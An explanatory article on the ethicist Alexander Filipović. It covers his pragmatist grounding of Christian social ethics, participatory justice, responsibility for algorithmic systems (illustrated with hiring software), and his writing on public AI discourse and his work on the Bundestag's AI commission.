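# Alexander Filipović on responsibility, human agency and the ethics of algorithmic systems

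## Who Filipović is and how he approaches ethics

Alexander Filipović (born 1975) is a German social ethicist who writes on media, digital technology and artificial intelligence. He holds the chair of social ethics in the Faculty of Catholic Theology at the University of Vienna. Much of his work on AI concerns algorithmic systems (software that ranks, recommends, predicts or decides by computed rules) and who is responsible for what they do. He studied Catholic theology, communication science and German literature in Bamberg, where he took his doctorate in 2006 with a dissertation on public communication in the knowledge society. In 2012 he completed his habilitation, the qualification traditionally expected of professors at German-speaking universities, in Münster. He was professor of media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy from 2013 until he moved to Vienna in February 2021. The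 University of Vienna's *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung* (2023), the invitation to his inaugural lecture, states that he wants to raise the level of public debate through constructive criticism, for instance of media communication. His chosen topic for the lecture was whether AI is a means of politics and what technical future democracy has.

He has also worked outside the university for most of his career. From 2018 to 2020 he was an expert member of the German Bundestag's Enquete Commission on AI, which was made up of members of parliament and outside specialists. From 2011 to 2021 he advised the German Bishops' Conference through its commission on media, according to his research profile at the University of Vienna, and he belongs to the Central Committee of German Catholics, a lay body. *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Alexander Filipović*, the biography on his department's website at the University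 of Vienna, lists him as a partner in the management consultancy dimension2 economics & philosophy until 2025, which is relevant to his writing on what companies owe the public. The author note to *Antiqua et nova*, his essay on the Vatican's statement about AI, lists a visiting post at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California. After four years as vice dean in Vienna, he became dean in October 2026. The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress named him as the new dean in *Wien*, a report of 3 October, and three weeks later quoted him as dean in *Theologie-Dekan zu Uni-Budget*, after a demonstration against cuts to university funding.

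### Christian social ethics

Filipović's discipline, Christian social ethics, has roots in Catholic and Protestant thought, and its practitioners ask whether institutions and social structures are just. If a landlord turns a family away because of its surname, an ethicist of individual conduct can say what the landlord did wrong, while a social ethicist asks about the tenancy law, planning rules and shortage of flats that left the family dependent on one landlord's goodwill.

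The Catholic branch of the discipline, to which Filipović belongs, is close to the Church's social teaching but distinct from it. Filipović (2015) explains in *Pragmatistische Grundlegung Christlicher Sozialethik?* that its scholars test the Church's positions on social questions as they would anyone else's, and may find them false. They have also largely given up the older natural-law method, in which a theologian read moral rules off a fixed order of nature. In *Christliche Sozialethik und der Primat der Praxis* (2022), Filipović divided what remains into three lines of inquiry, which ask what a good and just life is, how society works, and how a political community should regulate itself. A social ethicist therefore always needs ethics, sociology and political theory, and in Filipović's view needs no other disciplines.

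Filipović treats theology as a perspective on the whole undertaking and a reflection on how faith in God bears on the good and the just, rather than as a fourth subject. He holds that moral norms still require reasons that people in general can follow, so a reader without religious belief can judge most of his arguments about technology on their merits.

In 2015 Filipović described his discipline as dying out and wondered whether work on its foundations was a last act of resistance. In 2022 he still thought it was in danger of disappearing from the theological curriculum, partly because its practitioners could not agree on what held it together. He suggests that philosophical pragmatism could do so.

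### What he takes from pragmatism

Pragmatism is an American tradition that began in the 1870s in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and some friends met in a discussion group they half-ironically called the Metaphysical Club. John Dewey, who joined a later club of the same name in Baltimore, became pragmatism's most influential thinker. Following the historian Louis Menand, Filipović says these thinkers all saw ideas as tools that people develop together to cope with the world. In their view, ideas are provisional answers to particular situations and survive if people can adapt them.

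Applied to ethics, this changes where an inquiry starts. Dewey argued in 1896 that stimulus, purpose and response run together in ordinary action, and that people tell them apart only when the action meets resistance. A city housing office, for example, might always have let its flats in order of application. Its staff give little thought to fairness until a family with a seriously ill child is number four hundred on the list. The moral question arises out of the practice, when the routine stops working.

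The staff need other people's experience to answer that question. James held that a philosopher can decide which of two ideals is better only with the help of such experience, and he tied moral obligation to claims that actual people make. The family's claim therefore counts from the start, but so do the claims of the 399 households ahead of it, so the staff cannot just grant the family's claim. They try a new rule, see whom it hurts, and change it again. In *Von moralischer Erfahrung und verwirklichter Freiheit*, a review of Filipović's 2015 book *Erfahrung – Vernunft – Praxis* ("Experience, reason, practice"), Honnacker (2016) describes James's picture of ethics as a constant struggle for a better system, driven by the people whom existing ideals shut out.

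The book is the published form of his Münster thesis. According to Honnacker, Filipović first weighs three approaches already used by Christian social ethicists: Dietmar Mieth's ethics of moral experience, Hans-Joachim Höhn's version of discourse ethics (which grounds norms in the conditions of reasoned argument), and the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who look at what people are actually able to do and be. He then turns to Peirce, James, Dewey and George Herbert Mead. None of the four left a large systematic moral philosophy, so what Filipović calls pragmatist ethics is partly his own construction, pieced together from their work on knowledge, psychology and society.

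German readers have tended to hear "pragmatism" as a polite word for opportunism. Max Horkheimer, the Frankfurt philosopher who encountered the tradition in American exile, dismissed it as a crude philosophy of usefulness. Filipović answers by drawing on the Jesuit economist Hermann-Josef Wallraff, who in the 1960s and 1970s gave Catholic social teaching two jobs. The first was to protect basic rights and minimum values by saying "not like this". The second was to help develop solutions, which Wallraff refused to deduce from principles because only the people in a situation know everything that bears on it. He thought these people are still finding out what is humane, and that comparing alternatives that have been tried helps them do so. Wallraff called this "value-conscious pragmatism", though he feared the term would sound like a sales strategy.

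This answers the charge of opportunism, but a harder problem remains. If norms are to be found inside a practice, a thoroughly bad practice may supply bad norms, and the people involved may not notice. Filipović accepts that one cannot then simply bring in principles from outside and measure society against them, and he admits that pragmatism can have uncritical tendencies. He therefore borrows from Critical Theory, Horkheimer's own school, the idea that practice itself needs criticism and that people may have to find quite different ways of acting. He calls this reservation about existing habits "clearly unpragmatist". The safeguard thus comes from outside pragmatism, the tradition that was meant to hold the discipline together, and he only sketches how the two traditions fit.

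Honnacker also sees a strain on the theological side. James flatly rejected metaphysical principles that thinkers claim to know before all experience, and Dewey wanted a fundamental change in how people think about religion and church. She suggests that a theologian who adopts their method may have to reformulate much of theology. She expects less upheaval in Christian social ethics, and she credits the book with showing that pragmatism is not a hidden threat to that field and with laying a foundation for further debate. Filipović likewise wrote in 2015 that pragmatism would not overturn his discipline. He also cautiously suggested that pragmatism, rightly understood, would be the philosophy of Pope Francis's papacy, since Francis made present human suffering the starting point for what the Church does.

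### Participatory justice

The pragmatists also gave Filipović a reason to care about who takes part in solving social problems. He adopts Axel Honneth's reading of Dewey, in which a social change is an improvement if it removes barriers that keep members of society from communicating freely and solving problems together. Filipović concludes that excluding a group harms that group and also hinders the search for a solution, because the others lose what the group could have contributed. He points to Jane Addams, a social worker and close associate of Dewey, who opened Hull House in Chicago in 1889 to bring middle-class and working-class neighbours together and strengthen poor people's ability to help themselves.

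The German term for the corresponding demand is *Beteiligungsgerechtigkeit* (participatory justice), which means that everyone should be able to take part in, and contribute to, social and political life. It involves both receiving and contributing, because a person can receive a fair share of what a society produces and still have no part in producing or directing it. In Dewey's account of liberty, which Filipović quotes, a free individual does both, making a distinctive contribution and enjoying the fruits of living with others.

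In the housing office example, the city might now want to buy software that ranks the applicants. Officials will ask whether it is safe, including whether it protects personal data, whether it crashes and whether it makes more mistakes than the clerks did. These questions are necessary, but the vendor could answer all of them to the city's satisfaction without consulting any applicants. Someone who starts from participatory justice asks who can take part in shaping the system. They ask who decided that years on the waiting list count for more than a sick child, and whether applicants and clerks can see the criteria, contest them and get them changed. An applicant may know that a cheap flat an hour from her mother's carer is useless to her, but the developers will not learn this from the office's files if no form ever asked about it.

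How far one should follow Filipović here depends on which of two reasons for participation one accepts. The first is that people deserve a say in the rules that govern them. This is a claim about fairness, and it holds whether or not their say improves the result. The second is that excluding people makes the solution worse. Filipović supports this with Dewey's view that all reality tends to unfold its possibilities through connections between its parts, which is a large premise for a procurement decision. In the housing case, the missing line on the form is enough to make the second claim plausible, but in other cases someone would have to show that exclusion makes the solution worse. Participation also does not replace the safety check, since a ranking that everyone helped to design can still leak their addresses.

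Participation was a theme of Filipović's media ethics before he applied it to AI. *Medien* (Filipović, 2022), a chapter for a handbook of Christian social ethics, ends with a section on participation in and through public communication. The theme is also central to *Pragmatismus, Gerechtigkeit, Technikethik* ("Pragmatism, justice, ethics of technology"), the collection he published in 2026. The chapters listed by the University of Vienna follow the order of the title. Those on pragmatism include pieces on democracy as a practice and on feminism in media ethics, and one that shares its title with the 2022 article on the primacy of practice. Next are three chapters on participatory justice, including one about how having a share relates to contributing. Chapters towards the end discuss the human person and technology through the Catholic thinker Romano Guardini, and then AI.

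The AI chapter is the German version of a programmatic essay that Filipovic (2021) first published in English as *Ethical and Social Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay's subtitle mentions insights from Christian social ethics. In the collection, the chapter directly follows two chapters on the human person. The title reflects his discipline's habit of treating what is right and how social structures change as one subject.

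### Responsibility as a relation

Responsibility is a relation in which someone answers for something, to someone, by some standard. A sentence such as "the company is responsible" fills only the first of these four places. In *Verantwortung*, published in *Communicatio Socialis*, the media ethics journal that Filipović has co-edited since 2012, Debatin (2016) gave a fuller analysis with eight elements, which fit fairly easily into the four places. The "who" is the acting person. The "for what" covers the act, its purpose, the means and the consequences. The standard consists of values and norms. The "to whom" has two parts, because a person answers both to some authority, such as conscience or the public, and to those whom the act affects. In the housing office, whoever is responsible owes an answer to both the city council and the family at number four hundred, and an explanation that satisfies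 the council may not help the family.

It is easy to identify who is responsible when one person acts alone, but it quickly gets harder when several people divide the work. The media ethicist Debatin uses a newsroom as an example. A journalist writes the story, the editorial conference decides to run it, and a third person is liable under press law. Because everybody is somehow involved, responsibility can become so diluted that nobody is responsible.

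Software that learns adds another difficulty, because no one chose the rule it applies. In a conventional program, someone wrote the rule that puts the family at number four hundred, and one can ask that person why. A learning system derives its rule from data, such as twenty years of the office's decisions. The developers wrote the training procedure but may be unable to explain this particular ranking. The clerks who made those decisions did not know they were producing training data, and the official who bought the product saw only a list. If the system keeps learning in use, the rule may also have changed by spring.

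Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, a theological ethicist in Lucerne, observes that people sometimes use the complexity of AI as an argument against holding humans responsible for it. Debatin was not writing about AI, but his account contains two replies. First, he points out that people ascribe responsibility to those they regard as self-determining and accountable, and that it is not a natural property of an act. A chain of events with no obvious author is therefore a reason to assign responsibility for its parts beforehand. Second, he extends responsibility to some effects that nobody could have foreseen, because anyone who introduces something new has to expect surprises. On that reasoning, a company that sold a system because it learns has a poor excuse if it says the system learned something by itself. In his view, organisations have to specify from the outset, in their statutes and codes of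 ethics, who is responsible for which part of the work.

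## Who is responsible for AI systems: the 2023 report on ethical judgement

Assigning responsibility in advance only helps if the people involved recognise a moral problem when they meet one. In 2023, Filipović examined this skill with Susanna Endres, who works on the teaching of media ethics. They wrote the report *Ethische Urteilsfindung im Kontext von KI-Systemen* ("Ethical judgement in the context of AI systems") for Digitales Deutschland, a German project on digital media skills. They describe how a person reaches a moral judgement about AI, and then ask who else has to act.

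### See, judge, act

Endres and Filipović define an ethical judgement as a reasoned conviction about a practical problem that has a moral side. Choosing between coffee and tea is a practical problem with no moral side. Most decent behaviour, for instance among friends, needs no judgement because, as Dewey also held, reflection begins only when people are unsure what to do. Like Aristotle, they warn against expecting ethical judgements to be as exact as mathematics.

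Endres and Filipović use a method with three steps, see, judge and act, which goes back to Joseph Cardijn, the founder of the Young Christian Workers. They take the details from the theologian Konrad Hilpert. Seeing means clarifying the problem (the aims, the means and the facts), then the actors with their interests and the rules they work under, and finally the alternatives. Judging starts with connecting the case to ethical principles and making hidden assumptions about human beings explicit. One then looks for the ethical core of the problem, weighs the conflicts within it, and checks each alternative for consequences and side effects. Acting is a separate step because people can know what is right and still not do it, so Endres and Filipović say people also need empathy and the ability to handle their own feelings.

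Seeing is already difficult with AI, because few people notice it in a search engine, a bottle-return machine or a health insurer's chatbot. Endres and Filipović cite a 2021 interview study by Grimm, Müller and Trost in which media users mentioned such technology only in passing. Some technical knowledge helps, but Endres and Filipović think it is not enough, because AI also stands between people and the world and affects what they see of it.

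### Three tiers of standards

The standards for judging come in three tiers. The top tier consists of the guiding principles (*Leitprinzipien*), freedom and dignity, which hold unconditionally. Under the principle of dignity, no one may use people merely as means, discriminate against them or restrict their rights.

The guiding perspectives (*Leitperspektiven*) are security, sustainability and participation. They are more concrete than the principles but still apply to many uses of AI. Security includes reliable technology, but it also requires care from everyone who develops, sells or uses AI, because people are vulnerable in different ways. Participation means that everyone should have access to AI as a means of taking part in society, and that people should have a say in the politics of their technical surroundings.

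The guiding values (*Leitwerte*) vary with the situation. Endres and Filipović mention transparency, fairness, respect and people's control over their own data. Such values depend on culture and personal identity, and they can conflict.

The report says that people can relate the three tiers to each other in quite different ways, so the tiers are not strictly a ranking, though they look like one. It describes the task as noticing the conflicts and discussing them, preferably with others. This leaves a difficulty with fairness. A company that treats a group unfairly may have neglected a value that can be weighed against other values, or it may have discriminated, which dignity forbids outright. Someone has to decide which of these happened, because the tiers alone do not settle it.

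### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Endres and Filipović. A company has 200 applicants for office jobs and can interview 40 of them. It buys software that ranks applicants after learning from ten years of the company's own hiring decisions. 100 applicants have worked without interruption, and the other 100 have taken at least a year off to care for a child or relative. The software selects 30 people without a career break and 10 with one.

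The company first has to find out whether there is a good explanation for this gap. A recruiter reads all the files and considers 50 of the applicants without a break suitable, and 40 of those with one. Everyone the software selected is among these 90. Among suitable applicants, 60 per cent of those without a break got an interview (30 out of 50), compared with 25 per cent of those with one (10 out of 40). Suitability explains only a small part of the gap. The recruiter then looks at the old decisions and finds that earlier managers disliked breaks in a CV.

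The actors include the applicants, the recruiter, the manager who bought the software and the vendor. The company could keep the ranking, ask the vendor to retrain the software without data on career breaks, or use it only to check formal requirements and have people read the rest. Reading all 200 files takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Retraining is cheaper, but the software might still infer a career break from an applicant's age and years of experience.

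The ranking relies on the hidden assumption that an uninterrupted career shows commitment, which is hard to defend to a woman who spent a year nursing her father. The main ethical question is whether the company passed her over for something irrelevant to the job. If it did, this is discrimination, and dignity rules out keeping the ranking, however many hours it saves. The company still has to decide what a fair result would be, and there are at least two possible answers.

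| How the company fills 40 interviews | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| By the software's ranking | 30 | 10 |
| At equal rates for all applicants | 20 | 20 |
| At equal rates for suitable applicants | 22 | 18 |

Inviting 20 people from each group treats the groups alike, but it gives suitable people who took a career break a 50 per cent chance of an interview and those who didn't a 40 per cent chance. Inviting 18 people with a career break and 22 without one gives every suitable applicant a chance of about 44 per cent. However, the recruiter decides who is suitable, and may share the old managers' prejudice. Fairness also conflicts with people's control over their data, because the company can compare the groups only if it records who took time off to care for someone.

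The company might decide to use the software only for formal requirements, have two recruiters read the remaining files, and count again after the next round. The method has been useful because it made the company look at its hiring history before arguing about fairness. But the woman who nursed her father could not have used it. She received only a rejection letter and does not know that software ranked her or what happened to the other 199 applicants, so she cannot see the problem.

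### What each side owes

Endres and Filipović accordingly do not leave responsibility to individuals alone. They also name those who shape public debate, companies and lawmakers.

In the report, individuals still have many duties. Anyone can now produce texts and images quickly and without much background knowledge, so people are responsible for more. They should check whether a source is credible and look for signs that AI produced what they are reading or watching. Adults should protect children from harmful content, help them build their own skills, and consider the example they themselves set. Everyone should keep learning throughout life, because the technology keeps changing and taking part in democracy increasingly depends on understanding it.

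Journalists and others who shape public debate have a responsibility to tell people about the inconspicuous AI systems already in use, as well as robots and self-driving cars.

Endres and Filipović's view of companies follows Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for profiting from personal data. They think companies target people's psychological needs so skilfully that individuals can hardly resist on their own. Companies should therefore build values into their products from the start. Endres and Filipović also consider it legitimate to debate whether anyone should develop especially harmful or risky technologies at all.

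Lawmakers have a duty to the public to keep the rules up to date with the technology. Some AI systems should perhaps never reach the market, because individuals could not reasonably be expected to use them responsibly.

The report closes with proposals for design. Developers should label AI so that people can recognise it. They should also explain what using it entails, such as what happens to the data a person enters and what other data the system collects, although Endres and Filipović are not sure this is practical in every case. Finally, developers should tell users how to assess the quality of the output, and the report mentions ChatGPT's reminder to check its answers as a start.

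These proposals suit people who knowingly use AI, especially to make texts and images. In the hiring case, though, the user is the recruiter. A notice on the recruiter's screen that the ranking may contain errors is useful, but it does not help the applicant unless the company passes the information on. In *Transparenz, Fairness, Respekt und Verantwortung* (2024), the media ethicist Claudia Paganini would ideally like people to be able to follow an AI system's working step by step. Where the system is too complex for that, they should at least learn the main factors behind its recommendation. The applicant therefore needs to know that her career break counted against her, even if she does not understand the software.

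### How much one can ask of individuals

Endres and Filipović ask individuals to keep learning throughout their lives, yet they call full sovereignty in using digital media a utopia nobody will ever reach. Platforms make decisions for their users or steer them with recommendations, without disclosing how. Endres and Filipović also hold that people need freedom of action before they can take responsibility for what they do. If AI systems reduce that freedom, it seems people's responsibility should shrink too.

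This is consistent, because a person can have a duty to look after their health without any prospect of perfect health. Endres and Filipović add that society may demand AI skills only to the extent that lawmakers do their own duty and create safe spaces for using them. This is a good condition, because it stops a company or a government from answering every complaint with the advice to take a course. It is also somewhat circular, because Endres and Filipović say that citizens need these skills to help shape the rules. If citizens may wait for lawmakers and lawmakers wait for competent citizens, nobody has to begin. The sensible solution is for lawmakers to go first, since they can ban a harmful product before most voters understand how it works.

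Filipović returned to the subject in two essays in 2026. One of them, *Bildung und Medien* ("Education and Media"), examines how AI changes people's chances of taking part in society. When algorithms influence what gets attention, access to technology is no longer enough, and people must also be able to understand, criticise and help shape these systems. Filipović discusses the power of AI providers, disputes that technology is neutral, and concludes that participation and freedom need social rather than technical solutions. This goes further than the 2023 design proposals, because a label is a technical remedy.

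The other essay, listed by the University of Vienna, considers digital sovereignty from a theological and ethical perspective. It appeared in a volume on social media influencers edited by three scholars of theology and religious education. In *Digitalitätsethische Souveränität*, Höhne, Lindner and Pirner (2026) treat sovereignty as a key concept for ethics and education. They chose influencers as their test case because influencers matter so much to children and young people.

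The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes close to what Endres and Filipović ask of lawmakers because it combines skills with regulation, although its training duty covers a company's staff and not its job applicants. Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to ensure that their staff know enough about it, a duty that took effect in February 2025. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its suppliers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and make human oversight possible, while employers must assign competent people to that oversight and inform applicants that they are using the software. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. It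 also proposed replacing the companies' training duty with a weaker provision, under which governments and the Commission would encourage training.

### Who answers for a particular harm

The rejected applicant may find out about the software and want someone to answer for it. The recruiter trusted the list, the manager trusted the vendor, the vendor trained the software on the company's own decisions, and lawmakers allowed the sale. Endres and Filipović can say what each of these people should do better in future, and sharing responsibility widely makes sense for that purpose, but they do not say who owes her an explanation.

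Paganini adopts the media ethicist Rüdiger Funiok's idea of graded co-responsibility among everyone involved, including audiences and users. "Graded" suggests that some carry more responsibility than others, but Paganini gives no rule for dividing it. For cases in which a care robot makes a mistake, she points to a precedent in medieval thinkers who, following Thomas Aquinas, discussed responsibility and guilt when one party acts on behalf of another. In the hiring case, this would direct attention to the company, which handed the selection over to the software.

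Filipović had approached the problem from the developers' side five years before the report. In *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists*, Filipović, Koska and Paganini (2018) asked what makes a professional code binding in medicine, social work, journalism, public relations, advertising and engineering. The working paper is the English version of *Ethik für Algorithmiker* (2018), which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published as part of a project on the ethics of algorithms.

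The authors found ten factors that help a code succeed. Members of the profession need a shared tradition, a sense of belonging, personal commitment and training. They also need support from outside or above, through strong professional bodies, sanctions, money and academic reflection. The code itself needs a visible place in public life and people who keep working on it for a long time. A profession can do without some of these if it is strong in others. The authors admit that their evidence is fairly soft. Because it is hard to measure how far a code changes what people do, they looked for signs of success, such as whether students learn the code and whether practitioners know it. The ten factors are therefore plausible conditions for success, but the comparison cannot establish that any of them caused it.

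People who build algorithms have little of this in common. In 2004 Google put up billboards that showed only a mathematical puzzle, and invited those who solved it and a harder one to apply, whatever their training. In a software project, a business department asks for a function, an intermediary turns the request into a specification, programmers write the code and test engineers check it, and some of them may work for outside firms. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *An Ethics for Algorithmists* extends the term further, to everyone who commissions, designs or uses algorithmic systems. That would include the recruiter, and it is hard to imagine a professional body for all these people.

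The list of roles could still help the applicant work out where to look. Whoever specified that the software should learn from past hiring decisions made the choice that harmed her. Filipović and colleagues do not use the list this way. They write that once an AI system becomes a black box, it is no longer possible to determine who is accountable. This is too pessimistic for the hiring case. Even if nobody can explain an individual score, the company can find out who chose the training data, who approved the purchase and whether anyone tested the result.

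They end up doubting whether a separate profession of algorithmists is possible or even desirable. They argue that it would be quicker to write data ethics into companies' own codes. This is called corporate digital responsibility, and it extends corporate social responsibility to a company's data, software and AI. Filipović and Altmeppen, in *Digitale Verantwortung von Medienunternehmen*, describe it as a voluntary commitment to rules that go beyond the law. Drawing on work by Grigore, Molesworth and Watkins, they include duties that older codes did not cover, such as respecting employees' freedom from digital surveillance.

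There is good reason to want more than legal compliance. European data protection law allowed fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but Filipović and colleagues thought it secured only a minimum of self-determination. Their example was Tesla, which in its privacy policy at the time gave itself extensive rights to use customers' data and warned those who objected that their car might stop working.

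The six cases in the 2018 paper are professions, so they offer little evidence about whether company codes would do better. Filipović's former partnership in a consultancy is another reason to want such evidence. A voluntary code is also easy to drop when it becomes expensive. Endres and Filipović partly answered this objection in 2023 by suggesting that the state should supervise or regulate such self-regulation. They also hoped that unethical conduct would hurt a company's ratings.

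The 2018 paper favours corporate digital responsibility because it makes all employees accountable, not just the programmers, who are often freelancers. For the applicant, this could dilute responsibility again, as in Debatin's newsroom. A company code would help her if it named one person who must explain her rejection and has the power to reverse it.

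## How the public talks about AI: the 2022 essay on hype and fear

In the 2023 report, journalists and others who shape public debate share responsibility with individuals, companies and lawmakers. Filipović had explained why their part matters a year earlier, in an essay with Julian Lamers. *Die ethische Relevanz von KI-Diskursen* ("The ethical relevance of AI discourses", 2022) argues that AI ethics has to cover how people talk about AI as well as the technology.

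They define AI discourse as everything people communicate publicly about AI, from news reports and parliamentary speeches to expert opinions and fiction. They concede that one could reasonably ignore this discourse and study only the systems. Someone checking whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, for example, would seem to learn more from the company's records than from newspapers.

They look at newspapers anyway, mainly because public debate influences law. Politicians consider voters' attitudes when they decide how to regulate AI. Those attitudes depend on the public debate, and many who take part in it have interests of their own. If newspapers spread fear of AI, for example, politicians have to respond to worried voters, and companies and researchers may lose the public support that justified their funding.

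### The evidence up to 2021

The German terms for "artificial intelligence" and "AI" occurred four times in the Bundestag's plenary records in 2017 and well over 400 times in 2018. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, found that 48 per cent of Germans saw AI as an opportunity in 2017, 68 per cent in 2020 and 72 per cent in 2021. Filipović and Lamers take these results as a sign that early resistance was fading, but they point out that Bitkom wants Germans to lose their fear of the technology and that it published the results only as press releases with charts.

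The essay first draws on a 2018 British study of press coverage by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, who examined 760 articles from six news organisations over eight months. Sixty per cent of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the identifiable sources had ties to industry, almost twice as many as to academia and six times as many as to government. Right-leaning papers stressed the economy and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination and privacy.

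The German evidence comes from Fischer and Puschmann's *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* ("How Germany writes about algorithms", 2021), another publication from the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project on the ethics of algorithms. They collected about 18,000 texts published between January 2005 and June 2020 in national newspapers and on specialist websites, and used software to sort them into topics by which words tend to occur together. Business topics made up 42.5 per cent of the coverage, social and political topics 31.5 per cent and technical topics 26 per cent. Three people then read a random sample of 300 articles and 1,000 tweets. Of the articles, 42 per cent had opportunities as their theme and 12 per cent had risks.

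A third of the texts made specific recommendations, mostly that users and the public should learn more. Writers called for supervision and regulation much less often. Fischer and Puschmann warn against giving people the impression that they alone carry the burden of using these systems responsibly. Endres and Filipović later shared this worry.

These two studies document much hype and little fear. For evidence of fear, Filipović and Lamers rely mainly on a 2020 master's thesis by Ronja Fink. She found that journalists alternate between presenting AI as fascinating and as threatening, report what a system might do instead of what it currently does, exaggerate AI's competence, and portray it as almost completely autonomous. Her findings are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the two larger studies. It is therefore odd that the essay's example of harmful coverage is fear that damages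 companies and research. Filipović and Lamers expressly leave industry lobbying aside, although judging by their own figures, it seems the better place to start.

The essay also offers no data linking attitudes to regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Germans, if Bitkom is right, were more optimistic about AI than they had been for years. Someone can welcome a technology and still want strict rules for it, so a survey about opportunities is weak evidence of which laws people will support.

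Fischer and Puschmann stopped collecting data more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so their percentages cannot show how German newspapers cover AI today. They already suspected that the debate had moved on, because politicians in Berlin and Brussels had begun to work on rules. Parliamentary papers do show that politicians now discuss both extreme and everyday risks. One Bundestag paper from the parliament elected in 2025 deals with alarming safety tests of an advanced model. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a committee report from June, concerns a motion by the Left party about the social risks of AI in everyday life, especially when federal authorities use it.

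### Discourse as source, stage and object

Filipović and Lamers divide their claim into three theses. According to the source thesis (*Quellen-These*), an ethicist can gain moral insight from public debate. Philosophers in Kant's tradition would object that morality does not depend on experience. Like the pragmatists, Filipović and Lamers think people learn morally from experience, including experience with both real and fictional AI.

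They give an example from medical ethics where this made a difference. Academic writers on organ donation often treat altruism as a central moral idea, but when Schweda and Schicktanz held focus groups, they found that reciprocity, or giving and receiving in turn, was at least as important to the participants.

An ethicist cannot simply adopt what people say, and Filipović and Lamers do not want to derive what ought to be from what is. They recommend critical discourse analysis, a method that builds on the philosopher Michel Foucault, to find out who has power in a debate and how they frame the subject. This is essential with AI, because industry supplies a third of the sources in the debate, which makes it a poor sample of people's experience. The rejected job applicant would not appear in it, since she does not know that software ranked her. The organ donation case suggests that asking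 the people concerned is a better remedy than reading newspapers critically.

The participant thesis (*Diskursakteur-These*) is that ethicists are part of the debate they study, because they sit on expert bodies, advise political parties and give interviews. Like other participants, they compete for attention and form alliances. Filipović and Lamers think ethicists inevitably simplify and somewhat overstate their views to stand out, but also find out sooner which problems are urgent and where an argument might change something. Discourse analysis should help them notice when others are using them for their own ends. This danger is real. In *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus*, Funk (2024) describes a rush for the power to define AI regulation, in which ethics can serve as a guideline, a political programme or a business interest.

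According to the object thesis (*Objekt-These*), discourse is itself an object of ethical judgment. What people mean by "AI" keeps changing and depends partly on who is speaking. An ethicist can therefore start with the debate and its consequences instead of with a device. For example, if a vendor advertises its ranking software as objective, an ethicist can ask whether that word makes recruiters less willing to overrule the ranking.

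Filipović and Lamers warn that their own proposal could lead into a "constructivist trap" (*konstruktivistische Falle*), in which ethicists answer one construction of AI with another and never give moral reasons for preferring theirs. For example, a vendor might call its software objective while an ethicist calls it a machine for excluding people, and the better campaigner would win.

They reply that ethicists must not only analyse discourse but also take a position on the technology and what it means for society. But they add that this technology, as the object of AI ethics, is unavoidably a construct too. Ethicists can only define their object carefully and keep in mind that the whole debate consists of discourse.

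The reply begins well and then concedes too much. People decide what counts as AI, and they could reasonably disagree about whether a simple ranking program does. But the number of suitable applicants with a career break who got an interview stays the same whatever anyone calls the software. An ethicist can check both the vendor's description and her own against that number, and against what the applicants say once they know about the ranking. Filipović's pragmatism would support this answer, because pragmatists test ideas by what happens when people act on them. The essay uses pragmatism to defend experience as a source of insight, but not to escape the trap.

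### An ethicist on the Bundestag's commission

Filipović had been a participant of this kind himself, in the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on AI. The Bundestag set it up on 26 June 2018, according to *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, a notice from the Munich robotics institute MIRMI. Such a commission advises parliament and not the government, as a speaker explained in a discussion published by FIfF, a German association of computer scientists. MPs and outside experts have equal numbers of seats, in this case 19 each. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled extracts from its final report for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The report runs to about 800 pages and includes 71 dissenting opinions.

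In 2020 Filipović published a chapter reflecting on his work as an ethicist there. Its title describes ethics as an actor in the development of a digital culture, and according to its subtitle the chapter discusses how ethics relates to business and politics. In the 2022 essay, his participant thesis generalises from that position.

In its passages on ethics, the commission treated careful language as part of ethics and warned readers not to expect human learning or judgement when people use those words for machines. Its members insisted that only a human being can bear responsibility. But they also wrote that ethical principles help to promote acceptance, and that AI cannot deliver the promised prosperity without it. This can put an ethicist in an awkward position. Ethicists have little reason to object when people accept good technology, but if acceptance is the aim from the start, it is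 difficult to conclude that people should reject a particular system.

Very different groups liked the report. Bitkom (2020) praised it as a reference work of lasting value, and Schröder, the trade unions' expert on the commission, judged that it fully agreed with 15 of 21 union demands. This broad support may mean that the members found good compromises, or that they left some of the hard choices open. However, in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) found no convincing answers in the report to the questions AI raises for journalism.

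One hard choice was whether to sort AI systems into risk classes. The Data Ethics Commission, which advised the government, had recommended this in October 2019. Its plan, summarised in Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, had five levels based on how much harm a system could do, with a complete or partial ban at the highest level. Filipović and Lamers report that the Enquete Commission was sceptical about such a classification.

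However, the extracts in Schröder and Röspel show that it opposed putting AI under general suspicion and recommended special requirements only for high-risk uses. The transparency required of a system would depend on how critical the system was in the particular case. The two bodies therefore agreed that more dangerous uses need stricter rules. They seem to have disagreed about whether a general scale of classes is a good basis for those rules.

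Filipović and Lamers suggest that this dispute illustrates a pattern described by the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele. The parties to a conflict over technology usually share the same basic values and end up arguing about whether a risk is real, which turns a moral conflict into a disagreement about facts. In this case, nobody on either commission favoured discrimination. Filipović and Lamers add that people's values can affect how they calculate risks, especially with a new technology whose uses nobody can fully foresee.

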